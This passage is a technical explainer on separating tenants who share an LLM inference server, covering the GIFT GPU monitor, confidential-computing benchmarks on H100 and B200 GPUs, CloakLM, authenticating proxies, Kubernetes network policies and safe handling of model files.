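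Shi and colleagues analysed the GPU programs in advance and wrote a rule for each, describing how data moves from its inputs to its outputs. Before running a program, the monitor uses the rule to check that:

1. The tables of data are where the program expects them and have the right dimensions.
2. They do not overlap, unless the rule allows it.
3. Anything that vLLM presents as model weights has the model's label.
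4. The private data behind each output belongs to only one user.

If a check fails, the monitor does not run the program. Otherwise, it labels each output with its owner. In the experiment, the altered server combined Bob's request with Alice's KV blocks, which would fail the fourth check. The monitor also blocks reads of unlabeled memory, so a program cannot read data left by a finished request.

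GIFT keeps text encrypted in the server's main memory. The user's device tokenises the prompt and encrypts each token with the user's own key. vLLM only moves encrypted tokens. The monitor decrypts them just before they go to the GPU and encrypts the answer with its owner's key. A memory error like Bleeding Llama would then leak text the attacker cannot read. If vLLM gives the wrong owner for a prompt, decryption fails.

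### What GIFT costs and misses

On NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced throughput by up to 4.1% on vLLM and up to 2.3% on DistServe, another inference server. The monitor runs its checks on the CPU while the GPU is still busy with earlier work, so the checks rarely cause a delay. They used at most 1.24 extra CPU cores and 130 MB of main memory.

These figures probably leave out the time lost when users can no longer share cached prefixes. GIFT adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so the same words look different every time a user encrypts them. vLLM would then be unable to detect that two users' prompts begin alike, and the monitor's ownership rule would forbid sharing the KV blocks anyway. If so, GIFT also closes the prefix-cache leak between users. Shi and colleagues do not list prefix caching among the features they turned on for the tests.

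GIFT relies on the operating system, the hypervisor, NVIDIA's software and its own 5,600-line monitor being trustworthy. Quarkslab and NVIDIA have both disclosed flaws in NVIDIA's Linux driver, so Shi and colleagues' statement that CUDA has had no public CVEs in the past decade is too reassuring.

The rules must also be correct. Shi and colleagues wrote them partly by hand for 29 families of GPU programs, then used a testing tool to look for data movements they had missed. Any program outside these families needs a new rule. If its source code is unavailable, someone has to work out the rule by observing inputs and outputs, which can miss a leak. llama-server has its own GPU programs, so it would need a new set of rules.

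GIFT does not address side channels, so another program on the host could still learn about a prompt from timing. It also does not stop denial of service or detect a wrong answer. Every user's device needs software to tokenise and encrypt prompts, which is a more practical obstacle. Any server feature that must read or change the text would need to move into the monitor.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

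GIFT requires tenants to trust whoever runs the machine. Confidential computing is for tenants who do not trust the operator, such as a hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud provider. The inference server runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts the virtual machine's main memory with keys that the host never receives. Intel's version is TDX. Before sending any data, the tenant can request an attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the software running in the virtual machine.

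NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the GPU. The system encrypts data copied between the processor and the GPU, commands sent to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The provider's staff, or an intruder with root access to the host, should therefore be unable to read prompts or weights.

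Asad and Grunseid also write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths does not include that memory. *CloakLM* explains that the GPU controls access to its memory without encrypting the contents, because decrypting the weights on every read would be too slow. Someone who can attach probes to the hardware might therefore recover data from the memory.

### The cost of encryption

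Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, used newer B200 GPUs:

| Hardware | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Qwen3.5-9B, standard vLLM, small batch | 33% |
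| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Mostly about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, typical load | 1.5% to 3.6% |

Wang and colleagues report H100 losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower, confidential result. The table divides by the ordinary result, as is usual for a loss. They also report a 21.8% rise in time to first token for Mistral-7B, which is a poor guide to normal use. The test sent ten requests per second to a server that completed at most about 1.5 per second in another of their tests. Even without encryption, users waited more than four and a half minutes for the first token, so most of the increase comes from a longer queue.

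Asad and Grunseid traced the large losses on the B200 to many small delays. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the processor sends to the GPU, and vLLM sends about 185 commands for every decode step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

An ordinary step took only 4.5 milliseconds, so this was a considerable slowdown. The delay matters less with large models and batches, because each step takes longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200.

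SGLang loses time for another reason. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. NVIDIA's patches move the copying into the background, which cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without encryption. Combining a whole step's commands into one removes most of the other delay.

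An 8-billion-parameter model on standard software is therefore close to the worst case, and operators should measure their own setup before relying on the 1% figure. The 40 GB GPU in the example would probably need replacing too. That size is typical of the A100, which is older than the H100, and Shi and colleagues note that the closely related A800 does not support confidential computing.

### Why encryption does not separate users of one server

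The processor must decrypt data for the inference server to read it. If two departments share a server in a confidential virtual machine, both sets of prompts are readable inside the same process. A memory error would return decrypted text. The server would still answer faster when a guess matched the prefix cache, and a tenant could still load another's saved conversation. Attestation can confirm that the expected version of vLLM is running, but not that this version is free of flaws.

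Each department could have its own confidential virtual machine and GPU, but this would require a second GPU. Shi and colleagues propose an alternative, GIFT-CC, which puts GIFT's monitor and the GPU under confidential computing and leaves vLLM outside, where it handles only encrypted tokens. This protects users from each other and from the host's administrator. On an H100, GIFT-CC reduced vLLM's throughput by up to 3.2% and DistServe's by up to 6.7%. The loss reached 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens for the main model to check. Most of that loss came from confidential computing, and GIFT itself accounted for no more than 2.1%.

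CloakLM is designed to protect private models on rented hardware, where someone outside the server might copy the GPU's memory. Servers normally store weights in long continuous stretches, which makes a copy easy to reassemble. CloakLM scatters the weights in 2 MB pieces and rearranges them from time to time. In tests, an attacker could reassemble up to 11 GB of weights in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time with it. The server ran at its normal speed with CloakLM. CloakLM does not encrypt the weights or separate tenants' prompts.

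### A proxy that knows the tenants

In every design, an authenticating reverse proxy should be the only way to reach the inference server. Unlike the servers' own key checks, a proxy can identify the tenant, send the request to that tenant's server, limit each tenant's request rate and record who sent what. For a shared vLLM server, it can also set each tenant's cache salt.

The proxy should forward only full paths on an allowlist, because some functions under vLLM's protected /v1 prefix are unsuitable for ordinary users. According to vLLM's security documentation, one of them loads a LoRA adapter, which can change how the model behaves for others. This function is off by default, but if an operator turns it on, anyone with a valid key can use it. On llama-server, the proxy should block /slots and the functions that save and load conversations.

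A proxy may also need to change the contents of a request. vLLM lets a client attach an ID to an image, recording or video, and uses the ID to find results from earlier requests without comparing the files. If two tenants use the same ID for different images, the second gets an answer based on the first tenant's image. Someone who knows another tenant's ID could do this deliberately. According to the documentation, clients are responsible for choosing IDs that nobody can guess. Alternatively, a proxy can remove the IDs, and vLLM then identifies each file by its contents. Salts separate tenants in the prefix cache but not in the other caches that use these IDs, so they are not enough on their own.

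### Network rules for internal ports

A proxy protects nothing if tenants can bypass it. Kubernetes network policies can prevent this. Datadog Security Labs explains that once a policy applies to a pod, the pod accepts only the connections the policy allows. Incoming and outgoing connections need separate rules.

For an inference server, the incoming rule should allow only the proxy to reach the public port. If the server has several pods, they also need to reach each other's internal ports, but no other pod does. Without such a rule, a tenant's pod could send a pickle to an unprotected connection or commands to llama.cpp's RPC server.

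The outgoing rule limits what an attacker can do through the server. It would have stopped an Ollama server from uploading a copy of its memory to an attacker's machine. It can also keep vLLM from fetching images from internal addresses, such as the cloud service that gives machines their credentials. vLLM's documentation suggests that operators who limit images to approved websites also turn off redirects, so that an approved site cannot send the server elsewhere.

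Operators should test these rules by trying to connect from a pod that they should block. As vCluster points out, Kubernetes only stores network policies and leaves enforcement to the cluster's network plugin. If the plugin does not support them, a policy can look correct but have no effect.

Tenants who do not trust each other need separate Ray clusters, because network rules cannot separate tenants who share one. Ray is a system for running programs across several machines, and vLLM can use it for large models. Anyone who can submit work to a Ray cluster can run code on all its machines, so vLLM's documentation treats the whole cluster as equally trusted. By default, vLLM also copies nearly all the main server's environment variables, including any passwords and access keys, to the other machines.

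### Containers and model files

Each server should run in an unprivileged container, as a non-root user, and without access to the host's directories. An attacker who takes over the server then needs another flaw to reach the host. The same restrictions keep tenants away from the device plugin's socket directory. Operators who let tenants supply their own images can add a sandboxed runtime.

Model files need as much care as programs, because new flaws keep appearing in the code that reads them. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, reports several flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF readers and rates some critical. So only administrators should be able to add models, especially to a shared server.

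Before loading a downloaded file, an administrator can compare its hash with one from a trusted source. A match shows that nobody has altered the file, but not that its author was honest. Files from unknown authors belong in a sandbox that holds no tenant data.

### What the projects recommend

The official guidance supports most of these measures but differs on shared servers. llama.cpp's security policy warns about untrusted networks and recommends running different tenants' models separately, with strong isolation and separate networks. It also mentions side-channel attacks on GPUs but suggests no specific defence.

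vLLM's documentation accepts that tenants may share a server, and relies on a proxy, a firewall and cache salts to protect them. These measures control who can reach the server and what its cache reveals, but they do not protect one tenant from a memory error triggered by another. For departments with confidential records, llama.cpp's advice to separate them is safer, even though it costs two thirds of the KV cache in the 40 GB example.

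Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes both running different applications in one cluster and running a copy of the same application for each user. Giving each tenant its own inference server fits the second arrangement. How much separation the pods need depends on what tenants can run in them. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* advises operators to assume that tenants who can create their own workloads are running untrusted code. Clusters where tenants can do this probably need strict network policies and a small virtual machine around each pod.
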